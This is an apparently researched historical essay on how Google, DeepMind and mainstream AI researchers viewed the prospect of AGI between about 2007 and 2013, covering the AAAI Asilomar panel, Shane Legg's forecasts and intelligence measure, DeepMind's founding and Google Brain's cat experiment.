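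Goertzel wrote this down the same week and warned that he was paraphrasing from memory. The joke would not have worked if Google had been seriously planning for AGI, or if the audience had thought it should be. Yet 2030 was only 23 years away, far sooner than Silverstein's two or three centuries. Goertzel took the date as a semi-serious estimate, but suspected that Norvig had put it that far off so he could leave AGI to other people. If Norvig meant it, he accepted that AGI might come within decades but didn't consider it his department's job. According to Goertzel, Norvig saw himself as building useful tools that would speed up the work of later AGI researchers, along with everyone else's.

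Goertzel concluded that Google was making no serious effort at AGI. He thought a hidden project unlikely, because Google would have had to train dozens of its scientists to conceal it convincingly or keep it secret even from the research staff at its headquarters. He had reasons to welcome this conclusion, since Novamente would have struggled against a rival of Google's size, and he believed AGI required a deep theory of cognition, which made Google's approach look wrong to him. But he also reported looking for evidence against his view. He predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, it would buy it rather than build it, and seven years later Google bought DeepMind.

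Papers from Google's researchers fit Goertzel's impression. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and four colleagues published *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*. Their models were essentially enormous tables of word counts. To score the next word in a sentence, the program looked up how often that word had followed the previous four. If it had never seen that sequence, it dropped the earliest word, tried again and multiplied the score by 0.4. They trained models on up to two trillion words, and translations kept improving as the data grew. Their scoring method, which they named "Stupid Backoff", came close to matching a much more refined one.

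A few months earlier, Mahoney had explained on the Hutter Prize list why this might appeal to Google. He estimated that a program with one gigabyte of text will rarely find an exact match for more than about three words in a row, but that with ten terabytes it can match about five. "This is not AI, but it gets you closer," he wrote. The method still allowed many mistakes. One of Goertzel's readers complained that Google Translate had used *cerradura*, the Spanish word for a door lock, for the kind of lock a boat passes through.

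Alon Halevy, Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all at Google, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that human language is too messy for the kind of elegant theory that works in physics, and that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Page had expected progress to come from compute, and his researchers put more weight on data, but they all thought clever theories mattered less than most academics believed.

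Neither paper presents this work as a route to AGI. That is only weak evidence of what the researchers privately believed, since they may have kept quiet to protect their reputations, but Halevy stated his view more directly. In 2001, while still a professor at the University of Washington, he told a reporter that he was "not concerned at all" about whether AI would be friendly. He said the challenges of making a system even reasonably intelligent were so enormous that making it friendly would be easy by comparison.

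Later language models also learn by predicting words from huge amounts of text, although they use neural networks instead of tables of counts. In 2007 Google's researchers described their language model as a way to improve translation, but it was an early relative of the technology that would later persuade many people that AGI was close. Goertzel, who did believe in AGI, thought Google's emphasis on code and data could not lead to it.

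### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The best record of what leading researchers outside Google thought is the AAAI panel's report. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, commissioned the study in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 panel members also included Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng, who later helped start Google's deep learning project.

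The panel divided into three groups, which talked by email and telephone for several months. Nineteen members then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The chairs chose it partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA research. But Horvitz and Selman stressed that the biologists had faced urgent decisions about a sudden advance, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace that AI scientists found somewhat disappointing.

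Under the terms of reference for Horvitz and Selman's study, panel members would consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including the prospect that machines would reach human-level abilities or surpass human intelligence. They would also respond to the writings of Good and of Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a singularity.

In the interim report of August 2009, the chairs recorded "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", about a "coming singularity" and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They didn't report any view on whether human-level AI was possible or when it might come. One of the three groups was originally called "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but its part of the report is titled "Shorter-Term Challenges" and covers topics such as privacy and malicious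 software that learns about its victims.

So the panel doubted that AGI would lead to superintelligence, especially in a sudden or uncontrolled way. A member could have expected human-level AI by 2040 and still signed the report without contradiction. Page could probably have signed it too, since none of his public statements predicted an intelligence explosion. The founders and the panel differed in enthusiasm, but they were mostly answering different questions.

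The panel wanted to reassure the public by explaining "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm" and drawing attention back to shorter-term problems. The report doesn't give that rationale, and its only argument that an intelligence explosion is unlikely is the remark about disappointing progress. Some members also asked for a better definition of an intelligence explosion, which is odd alongside advice to tell people that one is improbable, although a group of 25 people can easily want both.

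AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a *New York Times* article about the study from 25 July 2009, the month before the interim report. The article's headline, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", was roughly the opposite of the panel's opinion.

### McAllester's dissent

David McAllester chaired the group on pace, concerns and control, which had examined the intelligence explosion. A member of the public later emailed him to ask whether anyone had made progress in "sharing the rationale". McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording. He himself thought people should not dismiss the possibility of "an AI chain reaction in the next few decades", and said he was trying his "very hardest to make it happen".

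This short email goes further than anything Page or Brin said in public during the decade. McAllester thought AGI was possible, might come within decades and could set off a chain reaction, and he hoped his own research would contribute. He had little obvious reason to exaggerate to a stranger, and he gave permission to publish a reply that put him at odds with his own panel. He might have changed his mind between the report and the email, but he described no change, and he separated the wording that others supported from what he "personally" thought, which suggests he had already disagreed at the time of the report.

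Horvitz was also less certain than the report implies. In a radio interview, he said that fearing a virtual receptionist might lead to a machine that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a jumbo jet. But when asked whether the singularity was therefore ridiculous, he said no, and that he had "mixed feelings."

We can't tell from the report how many other members had such doubts. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 25 put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century at 1%, and the other five put it at 30%. The average would be about 7%, and "overall skepticism" would be a fair summary, just as it would be if all 25 had said 7%. But only the divided panel would include people with a strong reason to leave for a company that took superintelligence seriously. Someone who later saw those five planning for superintelligence might conclude that researchers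 in the field had changed their minds, even though the five had held the same view throughout.

The panel's report is therefore good evidence that scepticism was the respectable majority position in 2009. It is much weaker evidence of what any particular member thought, and Selman's milder description of the mood, given some years later, does not identify individual views either.

### Success in AI in Russell and Norvig's textbook

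The standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, also gives a view of the mainstream, because Norvig and his co-author, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had to decide what every student should hear about. Its first edition, dated 1995, has a short section on what would happen if the field succeeded. In later slides, Russell quoted a passage that probably comes from that edition. It describes the confusion that can follow when someone asks AI researchers, "What if you succeed?" It also mentions futurists who had suggested that humanity's survival may matter less once humans have created higher intelligences, and ends, "Something to think about, anyway."

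The second edition, in 2003, included an argument that AI is possible by definition. In *Philosophical Foundations*, the chapter on objections to AI, Russell and Norvig define the field's goal as finding the best program for a given computer. A computer with k bits of storage has exactly 2^k possible programs, so one of them must be the best. This is a sound reply to philosophers who called the project impossible, but it doesn't establish that AGI is possible, because the best program for a given computer might still not be very intelligent. Like Page's argument from DNA, it also doesn't show how to find the program. The same chapter lists the risks of developing AI, and the last is that success might mean the end of the human race.

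The third edition of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook came out at the end of 2009 with a 2010 date. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), it gives one or two paragraphs to each of the first five risks, which include unemployment and loss of accountability, and more space to the possible end of the human race. That discussion now covers "Friendly AI", the idea of designing advanced AI from the start not to harm people. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* notes that the singularity appears as early as page 12, and AGI and Friendly AI on page 27. On page 27, the book also describes complaints from critics, including founders of the field such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, that AI should return to trying to build "machines that think, that learn and that create". Their complaint suggests that most working researchers were doing something else.

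MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) had an interest in showing that the mainstream took its ideas seriously. The "significant space" it described was a few pages in a book of more than a thousand. Still, MIRI reported that 1,200 universities used the book. Many of their students would have read about an intelligence explosion in a text co-written by Google's director of research, months after the AAAI panel had suggested telling the public how unlikely one was.

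## 2001 to 2011: Shane Legg's forecasts and the founding of DeepMind

By the end of 2009, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had written that AGI was possible, that it would probably arrive in the 2020s, and that far more powerful machines would follow. He kept publishing forecasts and later told several interviewers how he had arrived at them, so readers can check his recollections against his forecasts more closely than they can check most people's.

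### How Legg came to expect human-level AI

In 2023 Legg told TIME that he had made his forecast more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book. Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a podcast from October 2023, got a fuller account. Legg dated his beliefs to "around 2001" and explained them roughly as follows:

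1. Computer power would grow exponentially for at least a few decades.
2. So would the amount of data in the world.
3. With so much of both available, an algorithm that could make use of them would become very valuable, so people would probably find one.
4. Better algorithms would make computers and data more valuable in turn, which would attract more investment.
5. During the 2020s, people could start training models on far more data than a human experiences in a lifetime, and this would eventually lead to AGI.

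The last step is the weakest, because a machine might need much more experience than a person to learn the same things. Legg treated a human lifetime of data as the point where "big things would start to happen", but gave no argument that that much data would be enough.

Kurzweil probably gave Legg a timetable rather than an interest in the subject. Legg had already written a master's thesis on Solomonoff induction, according to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*, and he later reused parts of his 1997 work in his doctoral thesis. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer can carry it out, because it requires unlimited computation.

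In 2003 Legg began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who had extended Solomonoff's prediction method to choosing actions. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, considers every computable world it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg's return to university to study such an unfashionable subject is better evidence that he was serious than anything he said twenty years later, but it doesn't show what date he had in mind.

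### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

In a paper from the end of 2007, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared dozens of definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

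- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
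- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

In one of their example environments, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. The agent doesn't know in advance whether the coins are fair. A good agent starts by guessing one head and changes its strategy if the coins turn out to be biased.

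The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and the fifth number it produces is 58. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligent agents prefer the simple rule, so a measure of intelligence should reward that preference.

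Suppose, for illustration, that only two environments exist. In one, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from the one it pressed last time. This game takes 3 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/8. The other is chess, which takes 10 bits and has a weight of 1/1,024. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) A chess computer that wins every game but always presses the same button scores:

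0 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001

A simple learning program that soon masters the buttons, earning 0.9 of the possible reward, but never wins at chess scores:

0.9 × 1/8 + 0 × 1/1,024 = 0.1125

That is more than a hundred times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

The scale extends far above human level because nothing in the formula refers to humans. It includes infinitely many environments, with no limit on their complexity, and a person would do badly in most of the complicated ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a human would score, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might already compare well with people, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling signals from the eyes and ears.

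But AIXI is impossible to build, so we can't infer from its score how far above humans a real machine could get. Large differences in ability can also produce only small differences in score. In the example with two environments, a machine that played the button game perfectly and never won at chess would still get 99% of the maximum. A superintelligence might therefore score only slightly higher than a person even if it could do vastly more.

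Complexity, as the formula defines it, is also impossible to compute exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on a version of the measure that researchers could use as a test. Another difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the computer it is written for. Legg and Hutter replied that switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice. But even ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg told Patel that the problem remains unresolved, and that he now finds it more natural to compare machines with people in the kinds of environments people live in.

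*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection seems fair, because the number series shows that people who write intelligence tests expect simple answers, but not that simple answers are usually right in the world at large.

### Superintelligence in Legg's thesis and 2011 interview

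Legg finished his doctorate in June 2008 with the thesis *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008). In it, he called the title "deliberately provocative" and the topic "almost taboo" among researchers. He wrote that most of them remained very sceptical that truly intelligent machines would arrive in their lifetimes.

Most of the thesis is mathematics about agents such as AIXI, but in the last chapter Legg argued that the human brain is not the most intelligent machine possible. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts. A large supercomputer of the time could fill a room twice the size of a basketball court and use 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much power. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and the wires on a chip carry them about four million times faster. These comparisons make it hard to believe that brains are at a physical limit, but they don't show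 how to turn size and speed into intelligence. Legg accepted that designing a more intelligent machine might be beyond human ability. He still held his view about the limit when he told the mathematician Hannah Fry, on the company podcast *Google DeepMind*, that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit.

The thesis discusses three ways of building an intelligent machine. The first was to scale AIXI down until it ran on real computers, though no attempt had come close to the theoretical model's power. The second was to simulate a brain. Legg noted that the human cortex has about 10^14 connections, each of which might be active 100 times a second, and so made a crude estimate of 10^16 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer managed about 10^15. He reckoned that if his estimate was a hundred times too low, a powerful enough computer would take another ten years. The third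 was to evolve intelligence inside a computer, using a test based on the Legg–Hutter measure to decide which programs survived. Legg thought this might need more computing power than even the coming decades would provide.

Legg concluded only that it was "not obvious" that all these methods would fail. But he thought that once someone had credibly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, somebody would "for sure" build a much larger and more powerful one soon afterwards, leading to Good's intelligence explosion. This partly fills the gap that Good had left between human-level and ultraintelligent machines. Legg assumed that people would take the first step beyond human level by building a bigger machine, although it might be only slightly more intelligent.

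Legg wrote that superintelligent machines could bring unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He argued for starting work on the risks while the machines still seemed unlikely, because ethical debate moves slowly. He pointed out that people had argued for centuries about racial and gender equality, and in many places still did.

In a written interview in 2011, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also worried that once mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

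Legg still expected a team of people to take the first human-level system well beyond human level. He thought the machine would then probably start to improve itself, but he was unsure of a hard takeoff. Self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", because extra computer power might bring sharply diminishing gains. The same doubt applies to Chalmers's "proportionality thesis".

### The forecasts of 2009 and 2011

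Legg reviewed his predictions on his blog every year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, posted on 7 December, Legg (2009) wrote that for the last ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". This time he tried to be more precise. The most likely year (the mode) was still about 2025, but the mean was 2028, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He explained that he hadn't become more pessimistic, and that the mean was later because he gave some probability to the 2030s.

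Legg expected supercomputers to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, and concluded that hardware was unlikely to be the obstacle. He thought the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He was encouraged that the brain seemed to use reinforcement learning, and that experts told him they already had a good idea of how. The cortex was harder to understand, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would provide a substitute for it, perhaps from "deep belief networks", an early form of deep learning.

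In the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure that AGI would arrive within a particular 18-year window when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that they probably weren't representative. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on both subjects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, but he dismissed Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, as unlikely to help much with AGI, while conceding that he hadn't had much exposure to it. Shulman had the stronger argument, because Legg had reasons for thinking AGI might come in the 2020s but not for being 90% sure of the 18-year window.

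In the 2011 interview, Legg gave a wider range: a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. On 31 December 2011, he wrote on his blog that his forecast was unchanged, describing it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, provided nothing "crazy" happened, such as a nuclear war.

A log-normal distribution rises quickly to a peak and then falls away slowly, so its mean is later than its mode. Its median, the point with a 50% chance on either side, lies between them, and follows a simple rule:

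median³ = mean² × mode

The mode is 13 years after the start of 2012, and the mean is 16 years after. The median is therefore the cube root of 16² × 13, or about 14.9 years. That puts the 50% point at roughly the start of 2027, close to the 2028 he gave in the interview.

The later dates match much less closely. The blog's distribution reaches 90% in 2036, whereas in the interview Legg gave 2050. The distribution leaves less than a 1% chance that AGI would come after 2050, compared with 10% in the interview. He gave both forecasts within a year and said he hadn't changed his mind, so he probably chose round numbers for the interview without checking them against his curve. Even a careful forecaster's numbers can therefore be rough, especially for unlikely outcomes.

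In the December 2011 post, Legg also made a prediction that was easier to test. He expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato, one model for images, text and video games, came closest but did not appear until 2022.

### "50% by 2028" in later accounts

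Legg's forecast now usually appears as a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. His statements over the years were more varied:

| Date | Forecast | What he was forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 | "Roughly human level AGI" |
| 2011 interview | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Human-level machine intelligence |
| 31 December 2011 | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | Human-level AGI |
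| October 2023, to Patel | 50% by 2028 | A machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can |
| December 2025, in The Decoder | 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI, with full AGI three to six years later |
| September 2026, in CNA | 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI |

According to TIME, more than two decades before 2023 Legg predicted a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he had yet to change his mind. He probably did expect AGI in the 2020s that early, but the 2028 date seems to come from 2009, when he recalled his old forecast as simply 2025 and presented 2028 as the result of a more careful calculation he made that year. The mistake may be TIME's, since it was paraphrasing him.

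No known statement of the forecast dates from 2001. Legg's 2009 post is also a later account of what he thought around 2000, but he wrote it much closer to the time and before the successes of deep learning could have influenced his memory.

Legg's memory of his reasons is harder to trust than his memory of the date. In 2023 he gave the growth of data as much importance as the growth of computer power, but he didn't base any argument on the growth of data in the last chapter of his thesis or in the 2009 post. By 2023, language models trained on trillions of words had made the importance of data obvious, so he may have added it to his reasons in hindsight. He may still have remembered correctly, because the 2009 post was mainly about what he had learned that year.

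Another of Legg's recollections is more accurate. He told Patel that the success of language models fitted his thesis, because a system that is extremely good at predicting sequences is already most of the way to AGI. In 2008 he had suggested that a breakthrough might come from a powerful algorithm for predicting many kinds of sequences. But he also mentioned Bayesian networks, reasoning engines and "a dozen other techniques" that might suddenly advance, so he hadn't singled out anything like a language model.

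Other writers have added small errors. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There’s a 50% Chance We’ll Hit AGI* reports that Legg announced the 50–50 chance on his blog at the end of 2011, but that post gave only a mode and a mean. EDRM's *Shane Legg’s Vision* (2023) dates his return to university to 2008, though he finished his doctorate that year. These accounts get the middle of his forecast roughly right but omit that he thought 2025 the most likely year, allowed for a wide range of dates, and assumed no catastrophe.

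A forecaster can also change his mind while repeating the same number for years. Suppose Legg had kept his 2011 curve and only ruled out each year that passed without AGI. In October 2023 the curve would have given a 51% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, almost exactly the figure he gave Patel. By September 2026 it would have given only about 30%. Since he was still comfortable with 50%, either he had come to think AGI was more likely in the remaining years, or he was now forecasting something easier to achieve.

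Legg didn't define "roughly human level" in 2009, so it's unclear whether his forecast has changed. It has moved back to the early 2030s if he meant what he now calls full AGI, but has stayed about the same if he meant minimal AGI. He also predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did, and by 2026 he was among those saying it hadn't arrived.

### Researchers who kept quiet about AGI

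In a comment under his December 2009 post, Legg told a reader that most of the AGI researchers he knew didn't mention AGI in their papers, "for fear of being labelled a crank in academic circles where they work". This is good evidence that some researchers who believed in AGI kept it out of their published work, because Legg wrote it at the time, in passing, and had little to gain from it.

Legg's own thesis is a milder example. By his account, he had been predicting AGI for 2025 for most of a decade, but he gave no date in the thesis. He argued only that intelligent machines were possible "in the foreseeable future" and that even a small probability justified preparing for them. Someone who read the thesis but not his blog would greatly underestimate his confidence. He may have been protecting his reputation, or he may have thought a thesis should include only what he could defend to examiners.

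However, he was talking about people who already worked on AGI, and he didn't say how many of them he knew. His remark is weak evidence of what the thousands of researchers working on speech, vision or search believed. Suppose that 5 of 100 researchers believed AGI was coming soon, that 4 of those 5 kept quiet, and that the other 95 never mentioned it. Silence would be poor evidence that any particular researcher was a sceptic, but 95 of the 99 silent researchers would still be sceptics.

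Legg has also described plenty of genuine disbelief in AGI. In 2024 he said that people wouldn't work on AGI safety "because they didn't believe AGI will happen", and would tell him it was a hundred years away (ITPro Today, *DeepMind Co-founder*, 2024). He told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had both thought his forecast "pretty crazy". In 2009 he had recommended their papers to readers who wanted to understand AGI, but they apparently didn't share his belief that their research could lead to it soon.

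Legg told Patel that DeepMind made its first hire for AGI safety in about 2013. Even though this person had already published on the subject, Legg said, he agreed to work on it only part-time because he worried that giving up his other research would harm his career.

Despite the risk, Legg gave a talk on the singularity at the Gatsby Unit, the neuroscience centre at University College London where he worked. The abstract of another of his talks, on the events site Upcoming, ends with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. On Halloween 2009 he spoke to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. David Wood (2009) reported two days later, in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, that Legg's last slide presented a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Legg had a research post at a leading university throughout, so talking about superintelligence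 didn't always end a career.

### The founding of DeepMind

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London, according to TIME. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. They aimed to develop AGI and then use it to solve humanity's problems.

In August 2010, Hassabis described different approaches to building AGI at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference in San Francisco. The evidence of his interest in AGI therefore doesn't rest on later memories. But few other audiences would have welcomed the subject, so he risked less by speaking there than he would have at an ordinary machine learning conference. JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, the later profile that describes him pausing before the word "AGI", also quotes him telling a newspaper that AGI would master cancer, climate change and macroeconomics.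 The profile doesn't date that remark, so the remark isn't evidence of what he hoped for in 2010.

DeepMind had close ties to what Mallaby (2026) calls the "Singularity crowd". Hassabis had spoken at its main conference. Legg had praised the Singularity Institute in his thesis as perhaps the leading organisation working on safe AI, and had won a $10,000 prize from the institute's Canadian counterpart. Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, is the fullest later account and is based partly on more than thirty hours of conversation with him. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of" that crowd (quoted in *Book review*, an admiring discussion of the biography), which may be true of his opinions or his friendships.

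Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in DeepMind, belonged to the same circle. According to the review, Mallaby reports that Thiel invested in 2010 partly because backing AGI was contrarian. But Thiel had been interested in the subject for some time. Legg listed him among the speakers at the Singularity Institute's 2007 conference, along with Kurzweil and Google's Peter Norvig.

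Mallaby also writes that Hassabis thought safe AI had the best chance under a "singleton", with one elite group building superintelligence in a secluded research centre. Legg had argued nearly the opposite in a 2009 blog post about funding safe AGI. He criticised the Singularity Institute for wanting a single, centrally coordinated project, which he compared to betting on one horse. He preferred an organisation that would back several promising teams and drop those that failed to make progress.

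The two founders may have disagreed, or Legg may have changed his mind once he had his own company. The singleton idea may also have become important to Hassabis only later, when rivals such as OpenAI appeared. A document from 2010 would help settle this, but Mallaby's account comes largely from interviews given after DeepMind could no longer be the only serious project.

Legg's own memories of the company's early years are not entirely reliable either. "I guess we were the first AGI company," he told Patel, adding that DeepMind had "always" had an AGI safety group. But Ben Goertzel, Legg's former boss, was running the AGI company Novamente in 2007, and Legg's thesis describes Numenta, which Jeff Hawkins founded to build AI based on the cortex. Legg had also said moments earlier that the first person hired for the safety group joined in about 2013, so for its first three years the group can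 have been little more than Legg and any colleagues who shared his interest.

Legg was careful about whom DeepMind hired. He told TIME that he often talked to applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and how dangerous it might be, to see how they reacted. "A lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers," he said. DeepMind's early employees could therefore at least tolerate the idea, so their opinions are poor evidence of what other researchers thought.

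DeepMind's scientists were open about their goal in their published work. In their September 2011 paper on measuring intelligence, which listed Legg's DeepMind address, Legg and Veness wrote of "the quest for generally intelligent machines". In his interview that year, Legg was asked what milestone would mean that human-level AI was within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn to play a very wide range of games from images and sound, and apply what it learned in one game to others. DeepMind soon began work on the first part of this, using Atari video games.

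According to *Book review*, Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason "bizarre", and it is hard to reconcile with Legg's 2011 comment that the serious study of AGI's risks was still "fringe". The first reason is easier to believe, because the need for money was one of the main reasons DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014.

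## 2011 to 2014: large neural networks at Google and the purchase of DeepMind

DeepMind opened in London in 2010 to develop AGI. In 2011, a few people at Google in California began training neural networks far larger than any described in print. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In their best-known papers, both groups reported how well their networks recognised images or played video games, and made no claims about superintelligence. Evidence of what the researchers expected therefore has to come from their talks, blog posts and interviews, and from the terms of the sale.

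### Project Marvin becomes Google Brain

In early 2011, according to *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, ran into Andrew Ng in a company kitchen. Ng, a Stanford professor who had sat on the AAAI panel two years earlier, was consulting for Google. He told Dean about Project Marvin, a neural network experiment he had recently helped set up in Google X, the company's laboratory for ambitious projects. Dean joined for a fifth of his working time, the share Google expected employees to spend outside their main job. He suggested adding Greg Corrado, who had a background in neuroscience, and late that spring Ng's student Quoc Le became the first intern.

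Lewis-Kraus writes that the project was named after Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. iNFOnews' *Andrew Ng hates paranoid androids, and other fun facts* suggests the name may have come from the gloomy robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and reports that Ng disliked the association and renamed the project Google Brain. A tribute to Minsky might mean that the founders had AI's original ambitions in mind, but the name is poor evidence of what they believed because its origin is uncertain.

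Later accounts also disagree about when the team left Google X. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Google Brain* tentatively gives 2013 or 2014, while the laboratory itself, now called X, gives 2012. A newspaper report from June 2012, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012), settles the question, because Google's scientists told Markoff that the project had already moved to the division responsible for search. But Markoff also writes that the work began "several years ago", which is hard to reconcile with a start in 2011.

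Dean had been interested in neural networks long before the project. According to Lewis-Kraus, he worked on them as an undergraduate in 1990, and Dean (2022) recalls being interested in them that year, but these accounts aren't independent, since Lewis-Kraus interviewed him. Dean also writes that the networks of the time did well on toy problems and failed on real ones. He may therefore have returned to an old interest in 2011 because computers had become powerful enough for neural networks to work on real problems, which wouldn't require any belief in AGI.

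### Ng's "one learning algorithm" hypothesis

Ng had a reason to think the work might lead to more than better speech recognition. In *Deep Learning*, a set of slides from about January 2013, Ng (2013) presented the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, which holds that the brain learns to see, hear and feel by applying the same procedure to different signals. If that is right, researchers need to discover only one procedure, or perhaps a handful, instead of writing a separate program for each ability.

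Ng cited two animal experiments. In a 1992 experiment, visual signals reached the part of the brain's cortex that normally handles hearing, and it learned to respond to them. In a 1989 experiment, the same happened in the part that handles touch. A speaker in CBMM's talk *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex* at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complained that people often retell such experiments sloppily, but accepted that they show "some kind of interchangeability at some level".

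Sight, hearing and touch all involve working out what is in the world from sensory signals. Even if the cortex were perfectly interchangeable, a procedure that does this well might be no use for planning or reasoning. Researchers could also know that a single algorithm exists without knowing what it is, which was the weakness of Larry Page's argument from the size of human DNA.

Ng wrote on an early slide that he believed deep learning was "our best shot at progress towards real AI". A later slide described large brain simulations as a return to the big "AI dream". So by early 2013 he thought something like AGI was possible and that his own work might lead to it, though calling deep learning the best shot doesn't mean he thought it was likely to succeed. He gave no date, and the slides don't mention machines more intelligent than people.

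### The cat experiment

Google Brain became famous for an experiment that Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, first described in December 2011 and presented at a conference the following June. Dean, Corrado and Ng were among the authors. They wanted to know whether a network could learn to detect faces if nobody told it which images contained one. They proceeded as follows:

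1. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and reduced it to 200 by 200 pixels.
2. They built a network of nine layers with a billion adjustable connections. Units in the first layer each received a patch of 18 by 18 pixels, and units in later layers combined the results.
3. They trained the network to summarise each image and then rebuild it from the summary. A penalty encouraged summaries in which only a few units were strongly active.
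4. They ran the training for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. Each copy of the network occupied 169 machines, and five copies learned from different parts of the data while sharing their updates.
5. They gave the trained network 37,000 new images, including 13,026 faces, and searched for the single artificial neuron whose output best separated faces from everything else.

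That neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. When the researchers removed images with detectable faces from the training data, the best neuron's score fell to 72.5%, so the network had evidently learned about faces from the videos. The best neuron for cats was right about 75% of the time, and always answering "no cat" would have scored 64.8%.

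Dean told Markoff, "It basically invented the concept of a cat." That description was generous, because the detector was only ten percentage points more accurate than always answering "no". Nobody labelled any cats during training, but the researchers needed labelled images of cats afterwards to find out which neuron responded to them, which the network could not do itself.

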